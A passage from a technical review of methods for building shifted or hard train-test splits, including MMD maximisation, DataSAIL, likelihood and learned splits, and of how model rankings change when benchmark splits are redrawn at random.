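Swaps can also make the parts more alike. *Enhancing Automated Machine Learning via Homogeneous Train-Test Splitting Methods* starts from a stratified split and tries swaps within each class, keeping those that lower the sum of the MMD and a penalty for unequal class proportions. The same method would search for shifted splits if it kept swaps that raise the MMD instead. However, it tries at most 50 rounds of 20 swaps, which is very few for the paper's largest dataset of 253,680 examples. On that dataset, its split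 scored only 11.9% on a similarity scale from 0 to 100%, below the 28.7% of an ordinary stratified split.

The same experiments include an older method, Kennard–Stone, which fills the training part with examples as far from one another as possible. The resulting parts were very dissimilar, with an average MMD similarity of 6.9% compared with 80.2% for stratified splits. Yet the average F1 across 15 datasets was almost the same, at 0.865 compared with 0.866 on stratified splits. Individual datasets differed widely in both directions, from an F1 of 0.701 with Kennard–Stone against 0.964 with stratified splits on one dataset to 0.887 against 0.821 on another. One possible reason why Kennard–Stone splits are not always harder is that the training part takes the extremes, so the test examples lie between training examples. If the two parts traded roles, the model would have to extrapolate from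 the middle to the extremes, but the MMD would be the same, and none of the distances being maximised here accounts for this difference.

### Reassigning every example at once

Napoli and White also use k-means, with two clusters that become the two parts of the split. They prove that this clustering problem has the same solution as maximising the MMD.

The proof uses a standard fact about variance. Let SSq(S) be the sum of squared distances from each example in S to the average of S. This total equals the spread within each part plus the spread between the parts:

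SSq(S) = SSq(T) + SSq(V) + (|T||V|/|S|) × ‖μ_T − μ_V‖²

where μ_T and μ_V are the two averages. In the kernel's feature space, the distance between these averages is the MMD, so rearranging gives

MMD² = (|S|/(|T||V|)) × (SSq(S) − SSq(T) − SSq(V))

SSq(S) and the sizes of the parts stay the same whichever examples go where, so the MMD can only be raised by lowering SSq(T) + SSq(V), the loss that k-means minimises. In the worked example, SSq(S) is 210 and each part of the best split has a sum of squares of 101. The formula gives 0.5 × (210 − 202) = 4, again the square of 2. For the split in which the classes move in opposite directions, the sums are 145 and 65, which add up to 210, so the MMD is zero.

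The algorithm starts from some assignment and alternates two steps. It first computes the squared distance from every example to both averages. With an RBF kernel, the averages have no coordinates that a computer could list, but the distances follow from the kernel values alone:

‖φ(x) − μ_T‖² = k(x, x) − 2 × mean k(x, t) + mean k(t, t′)

Here φ(x) is the position of x in the kernel's feature space, and t and t′ range over the examples in T.

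The second step finds the assignment with the lowest total distance among those that satisfy the class-count constraint. Napoli and White write this as a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints and for which fast solvers exist. Each example has a variable that is 1 if it goes in the first cluster and 0 if it goes in the second. Requiring whole numbers usually makes such problems much harder, but they can drop the requirement here because the constraints have a structure, called total unimodularity, that guarantees a best solution without fractions. Since either cluster could become the held-out part, they solve the program both ways and keep the result with the lower total distance.

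With two clusters and exact class counts, sorting gives the same answer as the linear program. The algorithm ranks each class's examples by their distance to the first cluster's average minus their distance to the second's, then puts the required number from the top in the second cluster. The linear program becomes useful when the constraints are looser, for example if a class's share may vary by a few per cent.

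Suppose the worked example starts from the clusters {0, 3, 10, 12} and {1, 2, 11, 13}, with averages of 6.25 and 6.75. The lower values of each class are relatively closer to the first average, so the first cluster receives 0, 1, 10 and 11. This single step reduces the loss from 209.5 to 202 and finds the best split.

Neither step can raise the loss, and there are only finitely many splits, so the algorithm must stop. It stops at a local optimum, which may not be the best split. For example, if it starts from {0, 1, 12, 13} and {2, 3, 10, 11}, both averages are 6.5 and every allowed assignment has the same loss, so it can stop immediately with no shift. The usual remedy is to try several random starts.

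Napoli and White compared their algorithm with the swapping method of Wecker and colleagues, running each from 20 random starts on each of a dataset's four domains. Both methods used a linear kernel, equal halves and the same class constraint. Napoli and White identify the dataset as VLCS, a collection of object photographs, in the text, but as a set of humpback whale recordings in the figure caption. Their algorithm's loss varied less between starts than the swapping method's, by a factor of about 1,000 in one domain, 100 in two others and 1.8 in the fourth. Its average loss also tended to be lower. They conclude that the swapping method gets stuck in local optima.

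In each domain, all the losses Napoli and White plot lie within about 2% of one another. Even a difference that small can matter, because the MMD depends on the gap between the loss and SSq(S), which can be small. In the worked example, a loss 4% above the minimum means no shift at all. Because they plot only the loss, we can't tell how much shift the swapping method missed. The smaller variation is useful in itself to someone who wants to publish a split, since another team running the same code from a different start should reach a split with nearly the same loss.

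The kernel matrix becomes unwieldy for large datasets. The tissue-slide collection has 455,954 images, so a full matrix would have about 208 billion entries. Napoli and White use the Nyström method, which approximates the matrix from a random selection of rows. They used 2,000 rows, which contain fewer than a billion entries in total.

### Ranking within each class

Pintelas and Livieris use almost the same assignment rule, but with the Jensen–Shannon divergence in place of squared distance and with separate averages for each class. Every image has a list of probabilities from a frozen network. For one class at a time, the algorithm works as follows:

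1. Put a random share r of the class in the training part and the rest in the test part.
2. Average the probabilities in each part.
3. For every image, compute its JSD from the test average minus its JSD from the training average.
4. Rank the images by this difference, put the top share r in the training part and the rest in the test part, and return to step 2.

The loop ends when the JSD between the two averages stops rising noticeably, typically after two or three rounds. This convergence has been observed but not proved. The proof that k-means makes progress relies on squared distances, for which the average is the best possible centre, and that isn't true of the JSD in general.

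Each class has its own averages and its own random start, so the shifts within different classes may point in the same direction on one run and cancel on the next. Anyone who publishes such a split should therefore report the overall shift as well as the shift within each class.

Pintelas and Livieris also include a way to weaken the shift. After the search, they pick a random share ζ of each class's training images and swap them with the same number of random test images of that class. This keeps the class counts and the sizes of the parts unchanged. For photographs of skin lesions, with 10% of the data in the training part, the JSD fell steadily:

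| Share of training images swapped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSD between the parts | 0.445 | 0.316 | 0.229 | 0.163 | 0.110 | 0.069 |

On average, a swap multiplies the gap between the two parts' average vectors by 1 − ζ/(1 − r). With r = 0.1 and ζ = 0.5, 44% of the gap remains. The JSD falls faster, to 16% of its original value, because for small gaps it is roughly proportional to the gap squared.

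With this adjustment, researchers could run the same methods at several levels of shift and look for the point where their ranking changes. A single maximally shifted split can't show whether the ranking changes gradually or only at the extreme.

### Clustering first, then solving exactly

DataSAIL, by Joeres and colleagues, first groups similar examples into a fixed number of clusters, then assigns each whole cluster to one part of the split. It chooses the assignment by solving an integer linear program, which is a linear program whose variables must be whole numbers. Such programs can take very long to solve, but the fixed number of clusters limits the size of this one.

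One of their test sets has 7,831 molecules labelled as active or inactive in a toxicity test. A program that assigned each molecule separately would need more than 30 million variables, one for each pair, to record whether the two molecules are in different parts. Grouping the molecules into 50 clusters reduces the number of pairs to 1,225. In their experiments on toxicity data, about 50 clusters were enough for good splits, and using more than 150 didn't reduce leakage further.

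Keeping clusters whole makes the class-count constraint harder to satisfy. If DataSAIL grouped the worked example into two clusters, the clusters would be the two classes, and no assignment could put two examples of each class in each part. With the four clusters {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {10, 11} and {12, 13}, the constraint allows exactly the two splits discussed above. If similarity decreases in proportion to distance, these splits have the same leakage, because the distances between examples in different parts add up to 96 in both cases. The program could therefore return either one, including the one with no shift in the overall average.

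Users can therefore set tolerances for the size of each part and for the class counts. In a test on the 7,831 molecules, leakage depended mainly on the size tolerance. Joeres and colleagues had expected the class tolerance to matter too, but found no effect, and they warn against generalising from one small example. They also advise keeping the class constraint when similar examples tend to share a label, because without it the parts would have very different class proportions and the scores could be too pessimistic.

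*De Novo Structure Prediction from Tandem Mass Spectra*, a 2026 review of methods for identifying molecules, notes that maximising shift is not the same as minimising leakage. As shown above, the two agree when the dataset is split into equal halves and the kernel is used as the similarity, but test parts are usually smaller than training parts. If a dataset contains a tight cluster far from everything else and a scattering of isolated outliers, putting either group in the test part gives almost no leakage. With an RBF kernel, the cluster has a much higher MMD because its members resemble one another. Choosing the cluster therefore tests how a model handles one new kind of example rather than many unusual ones.

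The review also describes LoHi, a tool that solves its version of the leakage problem exactly but becomes impractical above about 50,000 molecules. When Joeres and colleagues ran LoHi on one of their larger datasets, it produced no result within 12 hours. DataSAIL was the slowest of the tools on average-sized problems but finished on every dataset.

In a follow-up, *Addendum*, Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2026) compared DataSAIL's splits with those published alongside several benchmarks. For the toxicity dataset Tox21, whose recommended split is random, DataSAIL reduced scaled leakage from 0.333 to 0.222. It also reduced leakage for most datasets whose publishers had designed a split to limit it. The exception was PINDER, a dataset of interacting proteins, where leakage was 0.0068 in the published split and 0.0140 in DataSAIL's. Unless the two splits differ in the sizes of their parts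 or in which protein pairs they discard, DataSAIL missed a better split.

### What the class-count constraint costs

In the worked example, the constraint removed 80% of the possible shift. Napoli and White measured how much shift it removes in real data, using 8,000 whale recordings. They divided the recordings into artificial classes of equal size by clustering their features, searched for the split with the largest MMD, and repeated this with different numbers of classes.

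| Number of classes | MMD between the parts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.221 |
| 2 | 0.187 |
| 10 | 0.161 |
| 100 | 0.138 |
| 500 | 0.129 |
| Random split | 0.001 |
| One recording site held out | 0.052 |

Going from 1 class to 500 reduced the MMD by 42%, and more than a third of that drop occurred between 1 class and 2. Even with 500 classes of only 16 recordings each, the split was far more shifted than a random one and had more than twice the MMD of holding out a recording site. This was probably a demanding test, because the artificial classes were clusters in the features. If labels were unrelated to the features, most splits found by an unconstrained search would already have nearly equal class proportions, and the constraint would lower the MMD only slightly.

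Napoli and White suggest a limit of around 100 classes for these data. Up to that point, the two parts differed from each other about as much as either differed from an unseen recording site, or more. They want this much difference because they use the split to choose a model's settings, and validation data should be at least as unfamiliar as the data the model will later be used on.

In some experiments, every domain also had to have the same share of each class in both parts. This reduced the shift on the tissue slides, lowering the MMD from 0.206 to 0.183. The choice of kernel made a bigger difference. A search with a linear kernel and only the class constraint reached an MMD of just 0.108, as measured with the RBF kernel.

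They also argue that with only two examples per class, a search could do no better than a stratified random split. This is slightly overstated, because although each part must get one example from each class, the algorithm can still choose which one. If class A's examples are at 0 and 1 and class B's are at 10 and 11, splitting them into {0, 10} and {1, 11} gives a shift of 1, while {0, 11} and {1, 10} gives none.

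## Can a model's own failures or features be used to choose the split?

Because a large shift doesn't guarantee a hard test, some researchers choose the split with a trained model instead of a fixed distance measure. The choice can depend on the probabilities the model assigns to examples, the features it computes or the mistakes it makes.

### Holding out improbable text

Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, hold out the examples to which a language model gives the lowest probability. They used GPT-2, a model from 2019 that predicts each word from the words before it. A text with words w₁, w₂, … gets the score

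s(x) = Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

The lowest-scoring examples are held out and divided at random into validation and test sets. GPT-2 can score the texts without modification, with a short prompt, or after fine-tuning on the dataset. For the fine-tuned version, the dataset is divided into three folds, and each fold is scored by a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the other two, so no copy scores text it was fine-tuned on.

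In SNLI, one of Godbole and Jia's datasets, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-2 scores the second sentence given the first and the label. They split each label separately, which keeps the class counts fixed, and do the same for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. The third dataset, SPIDER, has no classes because the task is to turn a question into a database query. For this dataset, they swap examples until every function and name in the held-out queries also appears in training.

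The table shows accuracy in per cent with the fine-tuned GPT-2. ELECTRA and T5 are pretrained language models of the same period. For the last column, Godbole and Jia reversed the rule and held out the most probable examples.

| Dataset and model | Random split | Improbable examples held out | Probable examples held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, ELECTRA-large | 91.0 | 82.6 | 96.7 |
| BoolQ, ELECTRA-large | 85.5 | 82.6 | 85.8 |
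| SPIDER, T5-base | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.9 |

The direction of the shift matters, and the MMD can't capture it. Training on common wording and testing on rare wording is hard, while the reverse is at least as easy as a random split. Godbole and Jia held out 40% of BoolQ but only 3.5% of SNLI, so the SNLI test examples come from much further into the tail, which may explain why the drop on BoolQ is small.

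Length explains some of the difficulty. Every extra word lowers the score, so long texts tend to end up in the held-out part. When Godbole and Jia instead held out the lowest-scoring texts within groups of equal length, T5-base's accuracy on SPIDER rose from 66.0% to 71.3%, still well below its accuracy on the random split. On SNLI, the same control made the test slightly harder.

Accuracy may also have dropped because the held-out queries are harder in themselves. In the split made using GPT-2 without fine-tuning, 25% of the validation queries were "extra hard" by SPIDER's rating, compared with 16% in a random split. If T5-base had kept its random-split accuracy at each level of difficulty, this change would have lowered its overall accuracy from 80.6% to 77.2%. Its actual accuracy was 64.8%, so the mix of difficulty levels accounts for only about a fifth of the drop.

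Human accuracy on SNLI also fell, from 88.7% to 83.6%, on the examples that several people had labelled. This 5.1-point drop is more than half of ELECTRA-large's, which suggests that some of the improbable examples are ambiguous or have wrong labels.

### Holding out a region of the feature space

In *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) use a model's features to choose the split. They fine-tune a language model to recognise hate speech, take its final-layer vector for each post, and group the vectors into between 3 and 50 clusters with k-means. An algorithm then assigns whole clusters to the test set, which must contain 10% of the posts and have the same class proportions as the training set.

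Subset-Sum-Split builds the test set from clusters whose class counts add up to the required totals, wherever those clusters lie. Closest-Split holds out one connected region. It starts with the cluster farthest from the others, adds its nearest neighbours while they fit, and fills the remaining places with the individual posts closest to the test clusters.

Closest-Split gave the larger and more consistent drops. On 22,317 Reddit comments, four BERT-family models had F1 scores of about 82% for the hate class on random splits, but mostly between 0 and 25% on Closest-Split. On HateXplain, a three-class dataset of 20,148 Twitter and Gab posts, F1 fell by around 36 points, to the level of random guessing or below. In some cases a model never predicted one of the classes.

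To check that the remaining data was still enough to learn the task, Züfle and colleagues tested the HateXplain models on a random tenth of the data, set aside earlier. These models did about as well as models trained on random splits. But the HateXplain models could hardly have failed this check, because the held-out region contains only about a tenth of the posts. Even a 36-point loss there would lower the overall score by roughly 4 points.

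It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from the shift. On a map of RoBERTa's features, the test posts lay between the normal and the hateful ones, where a model might struggle even after training on similar posts. Comparing models trained with and without other posts from that region would separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the posts. Koh and colleagues made a similar comparison for wheat photographs.

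It is also hard to say what such a split tests. Züfle and colleagues correlated the drops with several surface properties of the splits. On HateXplain, drops were smaller when the two parts shared more words (a correlation of −0.51), but on Reddit the link was not significant. Only the number of hate-keyword categories that were rare in training correlated significantly with the drops in both datasets (0.47 for Reddit and 0.32 for HateXplain).

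### Learning the split from mistakes

Bao and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, use a model's errors directly. Their algorithm trains two networks in alternation. The Splitter receives an example with its label and outputs the probability that the example belongs in the training part. The Predictor learns the task itself. Starting from a random split, each round has four steps:

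1. Divide the data according to the Splitter's probabilities.
2. Train a new Predictor on the training part with ERM, keeping a third of that part aside to decide when to stop.
3. Let the Predictor label the test part.
4. Adjust the Splitter so that it sends examples like the correctly labelled ones to training and keeps examples like the mislabelled ones in the test part.

Training each Predictor from scratch matters because a reused one would retain information about examples from earlier training splits. The rounds continue until the gap between training and test accuracy stops growing, usually within 50 rounds.

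Without further limits, the Splitter could make the test hard by leaving too little training data or by moving a whole class into the test part. Bao and Barzilay therefore minimise a sum of three terms:

L = L_gap + Ω₁ + Ω₂

L_gap is the cross-entropy between the Splitter's probabilities and the Predictor's record of right and wrong answers. Ω₁ is the KL divergence between the split's actual proportions and a target of 75% for training. Ω₂ is the sum of the KL divergences between each part's class proportions and those of the whole dataset.

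Because these are penalties, the split matches the class proportions only approximately. Suppose a dataset has two equally common classes and a quarter of its examples go in the test part. If the test part is 60% one class and 40% the other, Ω₂ is only about 0.03 bits, whereas a Splitter that gives every example a probability of 0.5 has an L_gap of 1 bit.

On MNLI, which has the same task as SNLI, a BERT-based model scored 79.4% on a random split but 27.8% on the learned split, below the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common classes. It scored so low because the learned split reversed a shortcut, like colour in the cats and dogs example. Sentence pairs with words such as "no" and "never" were mostly contradictions in the training part but mostly weren't in the test part.

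Re-splitting a dataset cannot reveal a shortcut that works for every example in it. If every polar bear stands on snow and every Samoyed dog on grass, no split can show that a model relies on the background.

Wrong labels are a more serious problem, because a good model's correct predictions on those examples count as errors, and the Splitter learns to put the examples in the test part. Bao and Barzilay tested this with handwritten digits by changing some of the labels at random. When they changed 10% or 20%, more than 99% of the wrong labels ended up in the test part. With 10% of labels wrong and the test part at its target size of a quarter of the data, about 40% of the test labels would be wrong, and a method would have to reproduce those errors to score well.

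Bao and Barzilay used the split both as a test and to define the groups for group DRO. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, where blond men made up only 0.85% of the training data. On the standard test set, accuracy for the combination of hair colour and gender with the lowest accuracy rose from 41.1% with ERM to 83.3% with group DRO, while average accuracy fell from 95.8% to 87.2%. The learned split was evidently related to gender in some way, although the algorithm never received gender labels.

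### Searching for regions a model cannot predict

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to tabular data. Its algorithm takes the examples in a compact region in the interior of the data as the test set, and divides the rest into 90% for training and 10% for validation. It uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that tries 20 candidate regions at a time, to look for the region where a simple model trained on the data outside it predicts worst. The simple model is either k-nearest neighbours, which averages the outputs of the most similar training examples, or support vector regression, which fits a smooth function.

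The task is to predict a number, so there are no class counts to hold. Nothing keeps the distribution of that number similar in the two parts either, so the counterpart of label shift is possible. The search also minimises R², which equals 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the test part's average:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error)/(variance of the true values in the test part)

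A typical error of 1 gives an R² of 0.99 when the true values have a standard deviation of 10, but −3 when the standard deviation is 0.5. The search may therefore select regions where the true values barely vary, even if the errors there are no larger than elsewhere.

Dimitriadis and colleagues used the hardest cuts to compare their model, CoGA2M, with LightGBM, a popular method based on decision trees. CoGA2M sums smooth functions of one or two features each. Across 22 datasets, its R² fell by 0.25 less than LightGBM's on average, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.49. The median difference was 0.12, and two datasets account for about 60% of the average advantage.

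These 22 datasets remained from an initial 40. Those left out included datasets on which both models had an R² below zero on the held-out region, which Dimitriadis and colleagues counted as a failure for both. But on one of these, a dataset of computer activity, R² was −231.8 for CoGA2M and −5.5 for LightGBM, and another showed a similar pattern. The result therefore supports smooth curves only where at least one model could still make useful predictions.

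### Making the hard split part of training

A hard split can also serve as a training tool. Gu, Sun and Xu (2024), in *Adversarial data splitting for domain generalization*, repeatedly re-split the training data while a model learns. In outline, they solve

min over θ, max over (T, V), of L(θ; T, V)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, T and V are the two parts of the training data, and L measures how poorly what the model learns on T carries over to V. One step looks for the split with the highest L, and the next changes the parameters to lower L on that split. Unlike CORAL, DANN and group DRO, the method needs no domain labels. Its abstract mentions no class-count constraint.

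*Adversarial Invariant Learning* describes a similar scheme for invariant risk minimisation, a method that penalises reliance on features whose link to the label changes between groups of training data. An algorithm looks for the most difficult grouping during training, so nobody has to define the groups by hand.

In both cases the test set is unchanged. Gu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on three benchmarks, and this comparison doesn't depend on whether the internal splits would make fair tests. Their work adds a method to the rankings, while the other splits described here could change how existing methods rank.

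### Does the split penalise the model that built it?

If one model's weaknesses determine which examples go in the test set, that model and similar models may score badly there even if they are no worse in general. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this with 18 pretrained language models and four datasets in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered existing test data rather than re-splitting the datasets, so the training data for the final comparison stayed the same.

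One procedure, adapted from an algorithm called AFLite, first fine-tunes a model, the adversary, on a small share of the training data. It then trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's features and removes every test example that enough of them label correctly. After several rounds, only examples that are hard to classify from those features remain.

Filtering with stronger adversaries produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80 and 90% on the full MNLI test data, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary. Some of this reordering is noise, since small differences can change the ranking when all scores are close together and not far above chance.

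Phang and colleagues tested each model on data filtered with that same model. Nearly all of the models ranked several places lower than on the full data, and none ranked higher. Noise doesn't explain this, because if filtering had merely shuffled the ranks, the weaker models would have tended to move up.

The filtered tests also contained more examples on which human annotators disagreed, and this disagreement grew with the strength of the adversary. So with stronger adversaries, the ranking depended more on the examples with the least certain labels. A learned split can similarly end up testing on mislabelled examples.

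Godbole and Jia checked whether their likelihood splits are also biased against the model used to create them, GPT-2 medium. They fine-tuned GPT-2 medium to write SPIDER's database queries and compared it with T5-base. If the splits were biased against GPT-2, it should trail T5-base by more on them than on a random split.

| Split of SPIDER | T5-base | GPT-2 medium | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.6 | 69.3 | 9.3 |
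| Improbable questions, fine-tuned GPT-2 | 66.0 | 57.2 | 8.8 |
| The same, with length controlled | 71.3 | 59.9 | 11.4 |
| Improbable questions, GPT-2 not fine-tuned | 60.6 | 50.9 | 9.7 |
| The same, with length controlled | 73.5 | 64.5 | 9.0 |
| Longest questions | 50.0 | 39.9 | 10.1 |

The gap averages 9.7 points on the four splits chosen using GPT-2's scores, almost the same as on the random split. One reason may be that the scores reflect how common a question's wording is, not whether GPT-2 can write the correct query. AFLite, by contrast, selects examples based on whether models answer them correctly.

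This is good evidence against a large penalty, but not against a small one. With 1,034 test questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a penalty of a point or two could go undetected. The comparison also covers only one of the three datasets. On the other two, SNLI and BoolQ, Godbole and Jia tested RoBERTa and ELECTRA, neither of which was used to choose the split.

Züfle and colleagues also trained each of their four models on HateXplain splits built from the other models' features. All the splits were hard for all the models, but each model did slightly worse on the split built from its own features. They conclude that one split can be used to compare several models. However, three of the four are versions of BERT and the fourth, RoBERTa, has much the same design, so these splits might be easier for a less closely related model.

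Cutting the data with k-nearest neighbours could also make the tabular comparison unfair to LightGBM. Dimitriadis and colleagues preferred these cuts because they expected them to bias the comparison least. But nearest neighbours and decision trees both fill a gap in the data mainly with averages of nearby training values, while a smooth curve can continue a trend across it. LightGBM, which is built from decision trees, may therefore do badly in the same regions where nearest neighbours fail. CoGA2M's average advantage was 0.31 on the 16 datasets cut with nearest neighbours and 0.07 on the 6 cut with support vector regression, but the medians, 0.12 and 0.08, are much closer, so this is only weak evidence.

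A split built from a model's mistakes can affect the ranking of generalisation methods through the model's training method as well as its architecture. Bao and Barzilay's Predictor learns by ERM, so their algorithm chooses test examples that the ERM baseline gets wrong. Another method could beat ERM on such a split just by making different mistakes, even if all the methods train the same network. The language experiments by Phang, Godbole, Züfle and their colleagues vary the pretrained model but not the training method, so they can't show how large this advantage is. One could measure it by building a split from each method's mistakes and checking whether every method drops in rank on its own split.

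## How much do rankings move when the split is only redrawn at random?

Re-splitting a benchmark changes which examples the methods learn from and which they classify. Luck in either can put one method ahead of another, even if the test gets no harder. So some of the ranking change on a maximally shifted split might have happened on any new split. Researchers can estimate how much by redrawing the split at random several times and measuring how much the rankings differ.

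### Measuring how well two rankings agree

Kendall's tau counts pairs of methods. If one method beats another on one split but loses to it on a second split, that pair has swapped. Without ties,

τ = 1 − 2 × (swapped pairs)/(all pairs)

Tau is 1 when the two rankings are identical, 0 when half the pairs are swapped, and −1 when one ranking reverses the other. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 data tables that contain text, translates a tau of 0.86 into 7% of pairs swapped. A pair tied in either ranking counts as neither agreeing nor swapped, and *Don't Pass@k* (2025) describes a variant, tau-b, that adjusts for ties.

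Spearman's rho looks at how far each method moves. If d is the change in a method's rank and n is the number of methods, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

Squaring d makes one long jump count for more than several short ones. Suppose five methods have these accuracies, with their ranks in brackets:

| Method | Standard split | New split 1 | New split 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82.0 (1) | 71.5 (3) | 72.0 (1) |
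| B | 81.8 (2) | 71.7 (2) | 69.0 (3) |
| C | 81.7 (3) | 71.9 (1) | 68.0 (4) |
| D | 78.0 (4) | 68.0 (4) | 66.0 (5) |
| E | 74.0 (5) | 64.0 (5) | 71.0 (2) |

On new split 1, A, B and C reverse their order, so 3 of the 10 pairs swap and tau is 0.4. On new split 2, E overtakes B, C and D, so three pairs swap again and tau is also 0.4. Rho is lower on split 2 (0.4, compared with 0.6 on split 1) because E moved three places.

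The first change means much less than the second. A, B and C were never more than 0.4 points apart, whereas E went from 7.8 points behind B to 2 points ahead. Yet only the first split has a new winner, so a change of winner isn't a good measure of how much a ranking has changed.

Near-tied methods easily swap places by chance. Suppose the gap between any two methods is normally distributed across random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the standard-split column shows their true averages. A is 0.2 points better than B, but B will come out ahead on about 34% of random splits, and their order will differ between two random splits 45% of the time. With a true gap of 1 point, the order differs only 4% of the time, and with the 3.7-point gap between C and D, it practically never does. Across all ten pairs, the average tau between two random splits is about 0.73, although neither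 the methods nor the difficulty has changed. If A, B and C were exactly tied, a second random split would exactly reverse their order one time in six, so even the tau of 0.4 on new split 1 would be unremarkable.

### Taggers that took turns being the best

Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, tested whether a published ranking would survive random redraws. They chose nine part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The taggers dated from 2000 to 2018, and each had reported the best result of its time on the standard split of the Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal articles. Three no longer compiled or ran properly.

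On the standard split, the other six taggers ranked in their published order, with accuracies from 96.46% for the oldest, TnT, to 97.74% for the newest, Flair. Gorman and Bedrick compared them using McNemar's test and found that every difference was statistically significant. The test uses only the words that exactly one of two taggers gets right. If the two are equally good, each should be right on about half of these words.

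They then drew 20 random splits, with 80% of the sentences for training and 10% each for validation and testing, and trained all six taggers on each. They did the same with OntoNotes, which contains much of the same text with new annotations. The table pairs each tagger with the one just below it in the published order and shows how often the higher-ranked one was significantly better, after correction for 20 tests.

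| Higher-ranked tagger against lower-ranked | Lead on the standard split, Penn Treebank | Random splits, Penn Treebank | Random splits, OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins against TnT | 0.68 points | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| LAPOS against Collins | 0.08 | 20 | 7 |
| Stanford against LAPOS | 0.13 | 1 | 0 |
| NLP4J against Stanford | 0.07 | 19 | 20 |
| Flair against NLP4J | 0.32 | 20 | 20 |

Most of the published order held up. The clear exception is the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS. On the Penn Treebank, the Stanford tagger was less accurate than LAPOS on only 2 of the 20 splits, but its lead was usually too small to be significant. On OntoNotes, it was less accurate on 14 splits. LAPOS's lead over the Collins tagger was also unreliable on OntoNotes.

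The Stanford tagger's lead on the standard split was larger than two of the leads that recurred almost every time. Neither the size of a gap on one split nor its statistical significance reliably predicted whether it would recur. McNemar's test accounts for chance in the choice of test words, but it treats the trained taggers as fixed, so it can't account for chance in the choice of training data.

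Gorman and Bedrick conclude that the Stanford tagger was overfitted to the standard split, but their random splits may instead have shrunk a real advantage. They drew these splits sentence by sentence, which puts sentences from one article in both the training and test parts. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in a single training article and only once in the test part. Random splits spread such words more evenly, so they should leave fewer test words that the taggers have never seen. The Stanford tagger had its biggest advantage on unseen words, tagging 90.6% of them correctly on the standard split against 88.7% for LAPOS. However, the tagger's lead was already down to 0.05 points, and no longer significant, on the standard split of OntoNotes, which supports Gorman and Bedrick's conclusion.

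Moving from a standard split to a random one can thus change both which examples happen to land in the test set and the amount of distribution shift. Measuring the effect of chance alone requires comparing random splits with each other. Søgaard and colleagues objected that random splits, too, overstate how well models do on new text, but the variation among random splits still measures chance.

Szymański and Gorman (2020) followed up with a Bayesian method that uses cross-validation on several datasets. It estimates the probability that one tagger beats another and the probability that the two are practically equivalent. When methods are nearly tied, these probabilities are often more useful than a ranking.

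### Graph networks and a change of winner

Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018), in *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, found larger changes. Graph neural networks learn from linked examples, such as scientific papers that cite one another, and a common task is to predict each paper's subject. Many studies had tested their networks on one published split of three citation datasets, Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. Shchur and colleagues trained four networks on that split and on a random split of the same size. They also ran a larger experiment with 100 random splits and 20 training runs on each. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and GraphSAGE is the max-pooling variant.

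| Dataset and split | GCN | GAT | MoNet | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, standard | 81.9 | 82.8 | 82.2 | 77.4 |
| Cora, one random split | 79.0 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 74.5 |
| Cora, average of 100 | 81.5 | 81.8 | 81.3 | 76.6 |
| CiteSeer, standard | 69.5 | 71.0 | 70.0 | 67.0 |
| CiteSeer, one random split | 68.6 | 67.7 | 66.8 | 63.1 |
| CiteSeer, average of 100 | 71.9 | 71.4 | 71.2 | 67.5 |
| PubMed, standard | 79.0 | 77.0 | 77.7 | 76.6 |
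| PubMed, one random split | 69.5 | 69.5 | 70.7 | 70.3 |
| PubMed, average of 100 | 77.8 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 76.1 |

All three datasets have a different winner on the second split. Tau between the rankings on the two splits is 0.17 for Cora, 0.33 for CiteSeer and −0.17 for PubMed. Shchur and colleagues call the new ranking completely different, which is a little strong, since GraphSAGE came last on both splits of Cora and CiteSeer. They also show only one alternative split, so we can't tell from this comparison how often the winner changes.

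Averaged over 100 splits, the accuracies of GCN, GAT and MoNet on Cora are within half a point of one another, while each network's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.3 points across splits and training runs. The network with the highest average came first only on the standard split for Cora, only on the other split for CiteSeer, and on neither for PubMed.

The scores moved even more than the order. On PubMed, all four networks lost between 6 and 10 points on the second split, which was not designed to be hard. They trained on only 20 labelled papers from each of three subjects, so their scores depended heavily on which 60 papers they got. With training sets this small, a drop of several points on a maximally shifted split would be weak evidence that the shift caused it.

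Randomness in training can also change the ranking of methods. On a dataset of Amazon products, GAT scored below 40% in 138 of 2,000 runs because of unlucky random initialisations. These runs pulled its average down to 85.7%, the lowest of the six networks tested, although all six had very similar medians.

Later work has the same problem with near-ties. *GraphNetz* (da Costa and Modenesi, 2026) ranked four common architectures on ten varied tasks. The average ranks ran from 2.10 for GraphSAGE to 2.90 for GAT. With ten tasks, a difference between two average ranks would have to reach 1.48 to be significant, so the order could easily be chance.

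On individual datasets, however, da Costa and Modenesi found many significant differences. GCN beat GAT by 1.8 points on Cora's standard split, with a p-value of 0.0005 over ten training runs. Shchur and colleagues had found GAT ahead by 0.9 points on the same split, with different training settings. Repeating the training can establish which network does better on one split with one set of settings, but the result may not apply to other splits or settings.

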